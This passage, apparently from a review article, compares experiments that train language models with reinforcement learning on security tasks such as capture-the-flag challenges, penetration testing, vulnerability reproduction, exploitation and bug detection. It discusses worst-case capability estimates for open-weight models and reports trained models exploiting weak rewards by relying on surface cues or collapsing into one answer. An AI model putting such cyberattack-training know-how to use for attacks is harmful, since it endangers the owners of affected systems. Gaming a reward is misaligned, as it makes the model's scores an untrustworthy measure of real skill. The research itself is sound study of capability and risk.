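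A second transfer test, with 135 multiple-choice questions on cryptography, is weaker evidence. The version with hints removed halfway raised pass@8 from 0.04 to 0.19. But the questions offered between four and eight options, so if each has one right answer, random guessing would give a pass@8 of at least about 0.66. Both scores are so far below this that they probably measure whether the model returned a usable answer rather than what it knew about cryptography.

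Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *unix-ctf*. They generated exercises in which a flag is hidden behind some feature of a Unix system, such as an unusual file format or a system log. They trained Qwen3-8B on these with GRPO and withheld 15 of the 155 hiding techniques. Each training machine contained eight flags, so rollouts in a group could earn different rewards even when none found them all. They trained one version of the model with GRPO alone. Before GRPO, they gave the other a short round of SFT on 492 successful attempts by Claude Haiku, to teach it the format of the exercises.

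| Model | Withheld techniques (225 exercises) | InterCode-CTF (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.6% | 23 |
| After GRPO | 27.6% | 32 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 43.6% | 23 |

The gain on the withheld techniques is too large to be chance, and it shows that RLVR taught something more general than the individual hiding places. But the withheld techniques were fairly similar to those used in training. One uses a compression format, and the training pool kept three other compression formats. Another uses a checksum closely related to one that stayed in training. In similarity to the training material, the withheld techniques fall somewhere between the familiar families and the Docker case in the TU Wien experiment.

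The two trained models ranked in the opposite order on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 picoCTF tasks that other researchers had assembled. The model without SFT gained 17 tasks that Qwen3-8B had failed and lost 8 that Qwen3-8B had solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The model's largest gain was in forensics, where it solved 6 of 15 tasks, compared with 1 for Qwen3-8B. That gain fits the content of the training but involves very few tasks. The model with SFT gained 11 tasks and lost 11. Many of its losses were simple decoding puzzles, while its gains included harder program analysis and forensics tasks.

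The model with SFT transferred worse even though it earned far more training reward, peaking at 27.0 points per batch compared with 1.45 for the model without SFT. One possible reason is that SFT tied the model too closely to the format of its own exercises. Another is that the 492 demonstrations came from the same library of techniques, and Bradway and colleagues describe withholding the 15 techniques only for GRPO. If some of the demonstrations used those techniques, the 43.6% would overstate transfer. This problem does not affect the 27.6%. Each model comes from a single training run, so the reversal could also be partly luck.

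Of the three views, *unix-ctf* lends some support to the one that RLVR can teach transferable skills, because the model also improved on techniques that never appeared in GRPO training. It doesn't show that the training created a new capability, because the original model already solved about one in nine of the held-out exercises and the researchers did not give it many attempts at the rest.

### Demonstrations and practice together

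In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the models Cai and colleagues used, to carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that look for weaknesses in a system. They tested it on benchmarks made by other groups and measured the effect of each part of the training separately.

The first stage used more than 500 expert walkthroughs of practice machines, which the researchers divided into 14,000 steps. The model proposed the next command, and GRPO rewarded it for matching the expert's. A program calculates this reward, but the reward measures agreement with an expert, not success at a task. The second stage was closer to ordinary RLVR. The model worked on InterCode-CTF for up to eight turns per attempt. It received a reward of 1 for capturing the flag, small rewards for commands that ran, and small penalties for commands that failed.

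Kong and colleagues then tested it on AutoPenBench, with 33 penetration-testing tasks, and on Cybench. The scores are pass@3.

| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| SFT on walkthroughs | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| GRPO on walkthroughs | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| GRPO on live challenges | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Both GRPO stages | 24.2% | 15.0% |

On AutoPenBench, each GRPO stage alone added two solved tasks, and the two together added seven, raising the total from 1 to 8. This fits the claim that RLVR works best once a model has the component skills, because the walkthroughs could have supplied knowledge that the model then learned to combine through practice. The evidence is only a handful of tasks, though. On Cybench, the full training added only three tasks, from 3 to 6, and the combined effect was no larger than the sum of the separate ones. As with Random-Crypto,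 there were too few attempts per task to identify a new capability.

SFT added nothing here, whereas it produced most of the gain in the TU Wien experiment. The two experiments used very different demonstrations. Normann and colleagues recorded a model working in the same environment as the student and kept its searching and mistakes in the recordings. Kong and colleagues started from published walkthroughs and had a language model invent the thought behind each command afterwards. Such thoughts can justify the right step without showing how anyone would have found it. Normann and colleagues saw a similar weakness in demonstrations from a teacher that knew the solution.

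Walkthroughs can work much better than this, however. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes Qwen3-32B completing 72.72% of AutoPenBench after fine-tuning on 1,000 walkthroughs, more than twice its score without fine-tuning. That model is four times the size of the one Kong and colleagues trained, and the two teams may have scored the benchmark differently, so the gap between 72.72% and 24.2% does not show that SFT is the better method. But the higher score does mean that the failure of SFT in *Pentest-R1* is better evidence about one model and one set of demonstrations than about SFT on security tasks in general.

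## What the training adds to models that are already strong

Much of the small models' gain was in basic competence, such as waiting for a program's output or finishing within the limit. A strong model has usually learned those habits already, so the small models' results don't show whether security training is still worth running on a better one. OpenAI tested this on an open-weight model in August 2025 and found almost no gain. In 2026, Xiaomi and a team of university researchers each reported large gains on vulnerability reproduction. The experiments used different tasks, tests and baselines, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

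### Extra training for gpt-oss-120b

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) tried to make the model as capable as a determined attacker could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, a strong training system and at least a million dollars for computing, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

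The starting model was a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. The new training used 264 public CTF challenges from contests such as CSAW and Google CTF. Some were at high-school level, some at college level, and some had no difficulty rating. They covered cryptography, program analysis, forensics, web security and other fields. The model worked in a container with a terminal and common security tools, and it could browse the web. The researchers blocked sites that carried solutions and saw no cheating through the browser.

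Wallace and colleagues used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, four rated easy and one medium. They expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the CTF challenges.

On the professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. Both scored below the comparison model, OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

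The team then tried other ways to improve the model's performance. They fine-tuned it on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and also on a version of those attempts that gpt-oss had reworded. They also had the model propose several next actions at each step and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or raised the model to o3's level.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts could take it. They fitted the curve

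pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α measures how much later attempts add. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is smaller, later attempts tend to fail on the same challenges as earlier ones. The fit gave 367 attempts for a pass@k of 75% on the professional challenges. To see how strong the overlap must be, suppose that the model solves 20% of the challenges at the first attempt. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance on every challenge, seven attempts would be enough to pass 75%.

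The number 367 is rough. The formula approaches 100% as k grows, which is right only if the model could eventually solve every challenge. If some are out of reach, 367 is too low. A caption in the same paper also gives hundreds of attempts as the number needed to reach 50%, not 75%. Even so, an attacker who searches open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of attempts on a live system would be hard to hide.

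### How much the small gain shows

The main scores on the professional challenges used 12 attempts per challenge, which makes gains on nearly impossible challenges easier to detect than gains on challenges the model already solves sometimes. If training raised the success rate on a challenge from 20% to 50%, its pass@12 (the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts) would rise only from 93% to almost 100%. If training raised the rate from 1% to 5%, pass@12 would rise from 11% to 46%. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that training did not bring many nearly impossible challenges within reach, but much weaker evidence against a gain in reliability, which is the effect Yue and colleagues would predict.

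The confidence intervals come from resampling the attempts on each challenge, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of challenges. A small gain and no gain therefore both remain possible.

Wallace and colleagues explain the result partly by comparison with biology, where the same kind of training raised scores substantially. Most of the biology gain came from the model no longer refusing and from better use of the browser. Neither could help on the security tasks, because the original model never refused them and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

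Their main explanation is that most failures were in general agentic skills. The model misjudged time limits, wasted time on slow commands, made errors in tool calls, overlooked hints, and gave up too soon on promising approaches or guessed the answer. It had already been trained extensively in such skills, so they were not surprised that security training added little.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because general failures are not always hard to train away. In the Linux experiment by Normann and colleagues, a small model often ran out of rounds after SFT, and RLVR on security tasks largely fixed this. The explanation therefore assumes that broad reinforcement learning had already produced the easy gains in gpt-oss-120b. Applying the same security training to an earlier version of the model, without the broad training, could test this.

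The choice of training challenges may also have limited the gain, because the original model already did well on the high-school ones. If it solved a challenge 95% of the time, about 44% of groups of 16 rollouts on that challenge would contain no failures, and those groups would provide no training signal under GRPO. The professional-level challenges could have taught the model more, but they were in the test. OpenAI doesn't describe its algorithm in enough detail to say how much this mattered, but any method that compares attempts at the same task has this problem.

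Wallace and colleagues list several limits of their study. The training set was small and weighted towards cryptography, and it included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Some skills may also depend on knowledge that reinforcement learning does not supply. The tools were basic, and systems that divide the work among several agents had done better in other studies. The basic tools could matter a good deal. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviews public benchmark results and concludes that adding an agent system improves a model's score more than moving to the next generation of models.

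Frontier models have improved greatly since that experiment. In 2025, even o3 failed all five ranges without hints. By the following spring, Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The review of CTF competitions also cites AISI's February 2026 finding that the length of security task a frontier model can complete reliably has been doubling every few months. These advances are consistent with OpenAI's diagnosis that a lack of general skill was holding models back, but they do not show whether targeted security training would add more to a 2026 model than it added to gpt-oss-120b.

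### Security tasks inside a much larger run

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained two open-weight models on a mixture that included vulnerability reproduction. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. MiMo-V2.6-Flash has 310 billion and uses 15 billion. Before reinforcement learning, both models went through mid-training on records of agents at work and through a short stage of supervised fine-tuning.

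Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, or about 25,000 rollouts. Rollouts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. Xiaomi puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Generating the rollouts accounted for 43.8% of Pro's cost, updating the model for 43.5%, and grading for the rest.

Programming made up 68% of the tasks and security only 4%, or about 63 security tasks per step. Over the 30 steps that Xiaomi charts, security accounted for roughly 1,900 groups and 30,000 rollouts. If a security rollout cost as much as the average one, the security part of Pro's training cost about $100,000. All of the security groups counted here carried a training signal, because the sampler discarded groups in which every rollout had the same result.

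For each security task, the agent received the source code of a real project, a compiled program to run and a description of a known bug. The checker accepted an input if it caused a crash of the same type and at the same location as in the original crash report. The run as a whole also used AI graders to judge design work and code quality, so it was not pure RLVR.

During reinforcement learning, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software development tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and Flash's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. A separate experiment used several agent programs, which connect a model to its tools. Average pass@1 rose from about 50% to 66% on three programs not used in training, so coding practice taught something more general than the format of one set of tools.

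Xiaomi reports that scores on MiMo Cyber Bench, its in-house security test, also rose steadily over the run. Its detailed account of training progress covers only coding, office workflows and visual design, so it doesn't break down the security gain as it does the gain on DeepSWE. Xiaomi also published scores for the finished models, but measured them after a further stage that distilled several specialised teachers into one model. The table compares these scores with those of Xiaomi's previous model and two leading closed models.

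| Benchmark | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| CyberGym (reproduction) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – | – |
| SEC-bench Pro (reproduction) | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | – | 79.1 |
| ExploitGym (exploitation) | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 30.3 |
| ExploitBench (exploitation) | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

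MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores far higher than MiMo-V2.5-Pro, but much of the gain may have come before reinforcement learning. On DeepSWE, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0%, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro already scored 58.4% when its reinforcement learning began, so about three-quarters of the improvement on that benchmark came from new pretraining, mid-training and SFT. The same could be true of the security benchmarks, but without a score from just before reinforcement learning, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from each stage. The CyberGym scores also come from a version in which Xiaomi had corrected faulty tasks, so they are not directly comparable with other developers' results.

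The two new models were trained on the same mix of reinforcement learning tasks and scored almost equally on CyberGym, the benchmark closest to their security training. On ExploitGym, however, Pro scored three times as high as Flash. Training on reproduction may have brought both models close to the maximum score on that task but left the step from a crash to a working exploit dependent on general capability. The CyberGym scores are close partly because there is little room for improvement above 95%, though, and even on reproduction, Pro was well ahead of Flash on the harder tasks in SEC-bench Pro.

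The comparison with closed models, however, suggests that general coding skill alone does not explain exploitation performance. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was within about two points of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, but well behind GPT-5.6 Sol on both exploitation benchmarks. This is only tentative evidence, because DeepSWE may overstate the ability of a model that practised mainly on programming. Security-specific training, or other general skills that DeepSWE does not measure, could explain the gap.

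MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 17.8% on *ExploitGym*, about the same as Mythos Preview in May. One version of the direct-training explanation for Mythos Preview predicted that open models could reach its level by April 2027. On this benchmark, an open model seems to have reached that level early, although the two teams may have run the test differently. Xiaomi improved the general training and added security tasks at the same time, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

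Large runs like these have their own failures. The cluster that hosted Flash's security tasks crashed between steps 15 and 16, and Xiaomi had to restart the run. Pro's run restarted after step 14 because the grader had become unreachable. Average rollout time also differed up to 66-fold between data sources, so the system had to keep more rollouts of the slow tasks in progress at once to keep each update from drawing too heavily on the fast ones.

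### A cleaner measurement on a 9-billion-parameter model

Xiaomi also ran a smaller experiment that does isolate security RLVR. The company first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 77.4 billion tokens of records produced by MiMo, 14% of which concerned security. It then used GRPO to train separate copies on coding, security, general office work and web design. The security copy trained on about 1,000 vulnerability reproduction tasks. The in-house tests used the same kinds of tasks as the training.

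| In-house test | Qwen3.5-9B | After SFT | After GRPO in that field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 |
| Security | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| General office work | 28.5 | 62.2 | 70.6 |
| Web design | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 |

This model is small, but it had broad training in agentic work and solved 31% of the security tasks before GRPO, so it counts as already capable on them. GRPO raised its security score by 15.7 points, nearly twice the gain in each of the other fields, but security also started lowest and had the most room to improve. GRPO closed about 23% of the gap to a perfect score in security, 22% in office work, 23% in web design and 17% in coding. By that measure, RLVR worked about as well on security tasks as on the others. SFT had contributed more than GRPO, with 25.6 points.

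This is better evidence for the value of security RLVR than the scores of the finished large models, because each copy started from the same model, but it covers only one kind of task. Xiaomi did not report how the coding copy scored on security or how the security copy scored on exploitation. The coding copy's security score would show how much of the 15.7 points general agentic practice could have produced, and is the missing result most relevant to OpenAI's explanation.

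### Training a planner for a stronger model

A developer can also leave the strong model unchanged and train a weaker one to advise it. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) did this for vulnerability reproduction in *Mastermind*. Their planner, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads the task and writes a strategy of at most 2,000 tokens that suggests where to look in the code and what kind of input to try. A separate executor model carries out the strategy. After a failed attempt, the system records what happened, and the planner uses the record to write a new strategy. The agent gets up to eight attempts of 15 minutes each and stops when one succeeds.

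Training a planner this way reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. A typical strategy has about 1,000 tokens, while a GPT-5.5 attempt processed about 1.7 million tokens of context. GRPO updates the planner only on the strategy and uses the long attempt to score it.

The planner trained first with SFT on attempts by existing coding agents, then with GRPO on 260 CyberGym tasks. For each CyberGym task, it wrote 16 strategies, in two groups of eight that covered different lines of investigation, and GPT-5.4 mini carried them out. One pass through the tasks therefore takes 4,160 attempts and allows at most 130 updates. At the speeds and reference prices that Du and colleagues give for their tests, those attempts would take about 470 hours of agent time and cost about $1,400, excluding the planner.

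The reward had eight levels of progress, from none to a full reproduction. Du and colleagues designed the levels so that the last step would matter most, but then took a logarithm of the reward. As a result, turning a wrong crash into the right one raises the reward by 0.37, less than the 0.51 for producing a candidate input at all. GRPO partly offsets this because it divides by the standard deviation, which still gives a lone success among wrong crashes a large advantage.

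The test used 200 other CyberGym tasks and three executors, none of which received any training. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Setup | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate attempts, no planner | 85 | 126 | 109 |
| Up to eight attempts with notes, no planner | 106 | 154 | 134 |
| Notes and untrained planner | 90 | 145 | 117 |
| Notes and trained planner | 120 | 169 | 142 |

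With GPT-5.5 as the executor, training the planner raised the success rate from 72.5% to 84.5%. The rate rose by 15 percentage points with GPT-5.4 mini and by 12.5 with GLM-5.1. The planner had practised only with GPT-5.4 mini, so the gains with the other two models show that it learned strategies other executors could use. Gains of this size would rarely occur by chance.

But an untrained planner is a weak baseline, because the system did better with notes and no planner for all three executors. Compared with that setup, the trained planner added 15 solved tasks for GPT-5.5, 14 for GPT-5.4 mini and 8 for GLM-5.1. If the runs were independent samples, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 6%, 16% and 39% of the time, respectively. All three differences favor the trained planner, and a task-by-task comparison might be more decisive, but the gain over the best untrained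 alternative is smaller and less certain than the gain over the untrained planner.

The planner also depended on the notes. With GPT-5.4 mini, the trained planner without notes solved 91 tasks, only 6 more than eight separate attempts without a planner. Adding the notes raised the total to 120. The training seems to have taught the planner mainly to revise a strategy after a failure, which its SFT examples demonstrated.

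Du and colleagues attribute the improvement over the untrained planner to GRPO, but they don't report results for a planner trained only with SFT, so the share that came from RLVR is unknown. In the TU Wien experiment, SFT produced almost three-quarters of the total gain. If the split was similar for Du's planner, GRPO added about 3 of the 12 points that GPT-5.5 gained.

GPT-5.5 also had more room to improve than its reputation suggests. Without a planner, it solved only 23.5% of the tasks at the first attempt, while OpenAI had reported 85.6% on CyberGym for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a special version of the model. The different version, the 15-minute limit and the agent software may all contribute to that gap, though the time limit is not the whole reason, since the average GPT-5.5 attempt ended in under seven minutes. With the trained planner, GPT-5.5 solved 47% of the tasks at the first attempt.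 The planner's direction therefore helped GPT-5.5 use abilities it already had, and Du and colleagues say that their method creates no new ability to execute attacks.

### What could explain the different results

The table sets out the main differences between the experiments.

| Model trained | Security training | Computation | Security test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 264 CTF challenges | Attacker's budget assumed to be at least $1 million | Harder CTF challenges and cyber ranges | Slight gain on CTFs, within the error range; 0% on ranges |
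| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Vulnerability reproduction, 4% of a mixed run | $2.6 million for the whole run | Reproduction and exploitation | Large gain over the previous model, share of RLVR unknown |
| MiMo's 9B model | About 1,000 reproduction tasks | GRPO after SFT on 77 billion tokens | Reproduction | 31.3% to 47.0% |
| Planner, with GPT-5.5 as executor | 260 reproduction tasks | 4,160 attempts per pass | Reproduction | 72.5% to 84.5%, including SFT |

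The number of tasks can't be the main explanation, because Du and colleagues trained on about as many as OpenAI did. OpenAI also had enough computing power, and the planner's attempts needed very little. More tasks probably help a model cover a wider field, but a few hundred can be enough to improve results on similar tasks.

The difference between the training and test tasks is a better explanation. OpenAI trained on easier CTF challenges and tested on professional ones and on networks where the agent had to chain many steps. Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model and the planner were trained and tested on the same kind of task. Vulnerability reproduction tasks also resemble one another, so a strategy that works on one project often has a close equivalent that works on another, whereas a cryptography puzzle and a forensics puzzle may share only the goal of finding a flag. The small model that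 Normann and colleagues trained showed a similar contrast between familiar weaknesses and the Docker scenario.

The share of tasks at the edge of the model's ability probably differed too. Xiaomi's sampler kept only groups with both successes and failures. Du and colleagues gave credit for intermediate progress, so the planner could learn from a group even when no attempt succeeded. OpenAI's training challenges included many that the model could already solve, but it had no successes on the ranges to learn from.

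Different baselines also explain part of the contrast. OpenAI compared the same broadly trained model before and after the security stage. The large MiMo gain was measured against an older model, and the planner's gain includes the effect of SFT. If OpenAI had compared its trained model with a version from before the broad reinforcement learning, it would probably have reported a large gain too.

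The two diagnoses of failure are harder to reconcile. Wallace and colleagues blamed weak general agentic skill, while Du and colleagues argue that strong executors know how to act but often choose the wrong strategy. The difference may reflect progress between 2025 and 2026, because a better plan can help a model much more once it handles its tools well. But the categories also overlap, since giving up too soon on a promising approach is a failure of strategy as much as of general skill. On that reading, training could have corrected some of the weaknesses that OpenAI found in gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI's 264 challenges were a poor way to do it.

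## Finding and repairing vulnerabilities

On defensive tasks, the checker often compares the model's answer with the record of a known bug instead of running anything. One reason, according to Li, Yu and Wang (2026) in *From SFT to RL*, is that vulnerabilities are hard to reproduce and often depend on one version of the software, so it is difficult to set up working environments for thousands of them. Public databases, however, already describe the bugs and link to the patches that fixed them.

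Three experiments from 2026 report scores for each stage of training. Li, Yu and Wang trained OpenVul, a 4-billion-parameter model, to detect vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained VulAgentRL, a 7-billion-parameter agent that can look beyond the function it is judging (*Graph Is the Verifier*). Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues at Cisco trained three smaller models to find the vulnerable files in a whole repository (*Antares*).

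In the two detection experiments, as on PrimeVul, a model gets credit only if it judges both a vulnerable function and its repaired version correctly. OpenVul must also identify the real cause of the bug. The Antares score is file F1, which combines the share of submitted files that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable files that the model submitted.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and RL | Frontier model, without this training |
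|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul (Qwen3-4B) | 7.5% | 15.0% | 21.1% | DeepSeek-V3.1: 22.5% |
| VulAgentRL (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) | 6.6% | 26.4% | 37.8% | Claude Opus 4.7: 27.3% |
| Antares-3B (IBM Granite 4.0) | near 0 | 0.198 | 0.223 | GPT-5.5: 0.221 to 0.229 |

SFT contributed more than reinforcement learning, as in most of the experiments on attack tasks. Reinforcement learning also closed less of the remaining gap to a perfect score than it did on attack tasks. It closed about 7% of the gap for OpenVul, 15% for VulAgentRL and 3% for Antares-3B, compared with about 23% for Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model on vulnerability reproduction and about two-thirds for the small Linux model from TU Wien. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but weaker rewards probably explain part of the difference.

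### Why a correct label is a weak reward

Li, Yu and Wang trained versions of the same model with four rewards:

- a bare label, with +1 for correctly calling the code vulnerable or safe and −1 otherwise
- the category of weakness, with +1 if the model's answer matches the recorded category or is directly above or below it in the standard hierarchy, and −1 otherwise
- the root cause, with +1 if a language model acting as judge finds that the explanation matches the known bug, and −1 otherwise
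- a specification written for each sample, which the judge uses to grade the type of vulnerability, its location and the reasoning

The bare-label reward left the model worse than it had been after SFT. With the category reward, the model collapsed into calling almost everything safe. Only the two judged rewards brought lasting improvement.

Rewarding only the label is a problem because most correct labels come from wrong analyses. In a sample of 400 answers from the untrained Qwen3-4B, the model correctly called the code vulnerable 138 times, but it had found the actual bug in only about 15 of those answers. A label reward would have reinforced all 138, including the roughly nine in ten that relied on faulty reasoning.

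Rewarding correct labels can also teach a model to rely on surface cues. A model that flags every function that copies data into a fixed-size buffer will often be right about the vulnerable ones. But the repaired version may contain the same copy operation with an added length check, and the model will flag that too. Scoring the two versions as a pair, with credit only if both labels are correct, exposes the problem because a cue present in both versions cannot distinguish them. During training, however, a label reward scores each version separately, so the model is still rewarded for half of its answers.

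The collapse under the category reward has a different cause. Naming the right category for a vulnerable function is much harder than calling a repaired function safe. Suppose the model names the right category in 3% of its attempts on vulnerable code and calls repaired code safe in 80%. With groups of eight rollouts, about 78% of the groups on vulnerable code contain no success and so provide no training signal. On repaired code, about 83% of the groups contain both successes and failures, and these all push the model towards "safe". Using equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions doesn't prevent this, because the repaired functions still produce more training signal.

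VulAgentRL shifted in the opposite direction when Li, Zhang and colleagues rewarded only the final verdict. The model called both versions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% under their full reward. Verdict-only training raised the paired score only slightly, from 26.4% after SFT to 27.7%, while random guessing would score 25%. OpenVul, by contrast, got worse when only the label was rewarded. The scoring may explain this difference, since VulAgentRL's test also checks only labels and so doesn't penalise a right answer with a wrong explanation.

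Rewarding a model for matching a stored answer works better when there is no easy default answer. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on threat intelligence, which involves translating security reports into standard identifiers. The model might have to choose one of 944 weakness categories, so a guess is rarely right, and "safe" is not an option. GRPO raised all four models' averages over 12 benchmarks, by between 7.4 and 20 points. Llama-3.1-8B went from 48.6 to 56.0. The 20-point gain was on Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, and some of it probably came from learning to answer in the required format.

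The large number of possible answers creates the opposite problem, because the model may never find the right one. For prompts with no fully correct rollout, Alam and colleagues showed the model the answer, asked it for a short justification, filtered the results and trained the model to produce the accepted ones without seeing the answer. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average to 60.2 but added only 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base. The method teaches the model to connect a description with an identifier, which mostly requires knowledge, so the results are weaker evidence about finding a bug in unfamiliar code.

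### Rewarding the right explanation

OpenVul's best result came from the specification reward. An answer that names the wrong vulnerability type scores −0.4. Naming the right type scores 0.4, with up to 0.2 more for locating the bug and up to 0.4 more for explaining its cause and consequences. Two correct answers can therefore receive different rewards, so GRPO can still learn when every rollout names the right type.

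This is no longer strictly RLVR, because a language model decides the reward. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, has the patch and the official description of the bug, so its task is more like marking with an answer key than judging quality. The researchers checked 400 of its decisions by hand and found one error. A smaller judge, GPT-4.1 mini, made 59 errors, most of them when the model had named a plausible type of vulnerability but was wrong about the bug itself. To test whether OpenVul had merely learned to write answers that its own judge would accept, Li, Yu and Wang scored the finished model with a different judge, and the result fell only from 21.1% to 20.9%.

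With eight attempts per pair, the share of pairs that the model got right at least once rose from 34.6% after SFT to 47.0% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore did not narrow what the model could find within eight attempts, though Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross only at much larger numbers of attempts. The 47.0% also shows that the model's skill is uneven across pairs, since eight attempts would solve about 85% of them if each had the same 21% chance. A high score over eight attempts is less useful here than in a capture-the-flag challenge, because the user can't tell which of eight bug reports is right.

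GRPO did much worse without any SFT beforehand. With five passes through the SFT data instead of three, the single-attempt score after GRPO was 9.1% lower in relative terms, and the score over eight attempts fell sharply. The researchers attribute these drops to the model copying its teacher too closely and so trying fewer approaches. GRPO took about 384 GPU hours, compared with about 16 for all the SFT and preference training. Preference training, which learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, reached 16.9% at best.

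The source of the demonstrations also mattered. Some earlier detection models had learned from explanations by a teacher that already knew the answer. When Li, Yu and Wang tried this, the student invented bug identifiers and vulnerability types that were not in the code. The student scored three times as high when it learned from demonstrations by a teacher that had to find the bug itself, filtered for correctness. Normann and colleagues had found a smaller difference in the same direction with Linux agents. *Minerva* shows that giving the teacher the answer in advance can still help, but its filters removed explanations that leaked the answer or were poorly grounded, and its task depends less on searching through code.

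One result complicates the advice to train on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. Before GRPO, the researchers removed every pair that the model had got right in all eight attempts or in none. The final score fell from 18.8% to 16.0%, with the simpler root-cause reward used in both runs. Sorting the pairs from easy to hard did not help either. One likely reason the filter hurt is that it selected whole pairs, while GRPO learns from each function separately. If a model finds the bug only in attempts 1 and 2 and recognises the repaired version only in attempts 3 to 8, it gets no pair fully right, but both functions still provide a training signal. Eight attempts are also too few to show that a task will not become useful as the model improves.

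*VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study by largely the same team, addressed the pull towards "safe" by giving more weight to vulnerable samples and difficult ones. Its model, also trained from Qwen3-4B, reached 22.6% with one attempt and 53.9% with eight, compared with 19.9% and 44.9% without the extra weights. The much larger gpt-oss-120b, which served as the judge in both studies, scored 22.2%, about the same as the trained model's 22.6%.

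### Checking evidence against a graph of the code

A single function often doesn't contain enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable. A function that reads from a buffer, for example, may be safe only because every caller has already checked the length. Li, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 examine 138 vulnerable functions, and it judged that 99 of them (71.7%) required evidence from elsewhere in the project.

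VulAgentRL gathers that evidence from a code property graph, a map of the program in which each node is a piece of code and the links show structure, function calls and the flow of data. The agent queries the graph for callers, called functions or data paths, then reports a verdict, a category of weakness and the nodes that support its conclusion. Since each node has a fixed number, a program can compare the cited nodes exactly, without matching text. The reward weights the verdict at 0.6 and the category and cited evidence at 0.2 each. A correct verdict with no supporting evidence therefore earns more than a wrong verdict with perfect evidence.

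Adding the parts one at a time shows what each contributed.

| Training | Both versions right | Accuracy on single functions | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 52.3% | 0 |
| SFT | 26.4% | 54.5% | 7.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO on the verdict | 27.7% | 56.7% | 5.6 |
| With the category added | 28.9% | 58.6% | 4.6 |
| With the evidence added | 37.8% | 63.3% | 4.3 |

Most of the gain from reinforcement learning appeared only when evidence counted toward the score, even though evidence made up a fifth of the reward. The trained agent also made fewer queries, so it had learned to investigate more selectively.

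The verifier checks the agent's citations against those of a teacher, Claude Opus 4.7, which had investigated the same functions with the same tools. It doesn't check whether the cited code proves the vulnerability, and an agent that makes a valid argument from different graph nodes gets no reward for evidence. Part of the final gain may therefore come from further imitation of the teacher, much like the reward in *Pentest-R1* for matching an expert's next command.

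The comparison with Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 27.3%, is also uneven because Opus saw only the function, while VulAgentRL could query the rest of the project. By the researchers' estimate, most vulnerable functions can't be judged from their own code alone. Opus had used the graph to produce the training examples, but they report no test score for Opus with the graph. The result shows that a small agent with access to the project can beat a frontier model without it, but does not show whether training made up for the difference in general ability.

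SFT was necessary here. When GRPO started from the original model, the agent made no tool queries during the whole run, so GRPO could not compare rollouts that investigated with rollouts that guessed.

### Locating the vulnerable files

The Antares models, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, face a larger search. Each model receives a general description of a category of weakness and read-only access to a repository, and can run up to 15 terminal commands before it submits a list of files. The reward depends on how well the list matches the files known to be vulnerable, with smaller terms for valid tool calls, exploration and a proper submission.

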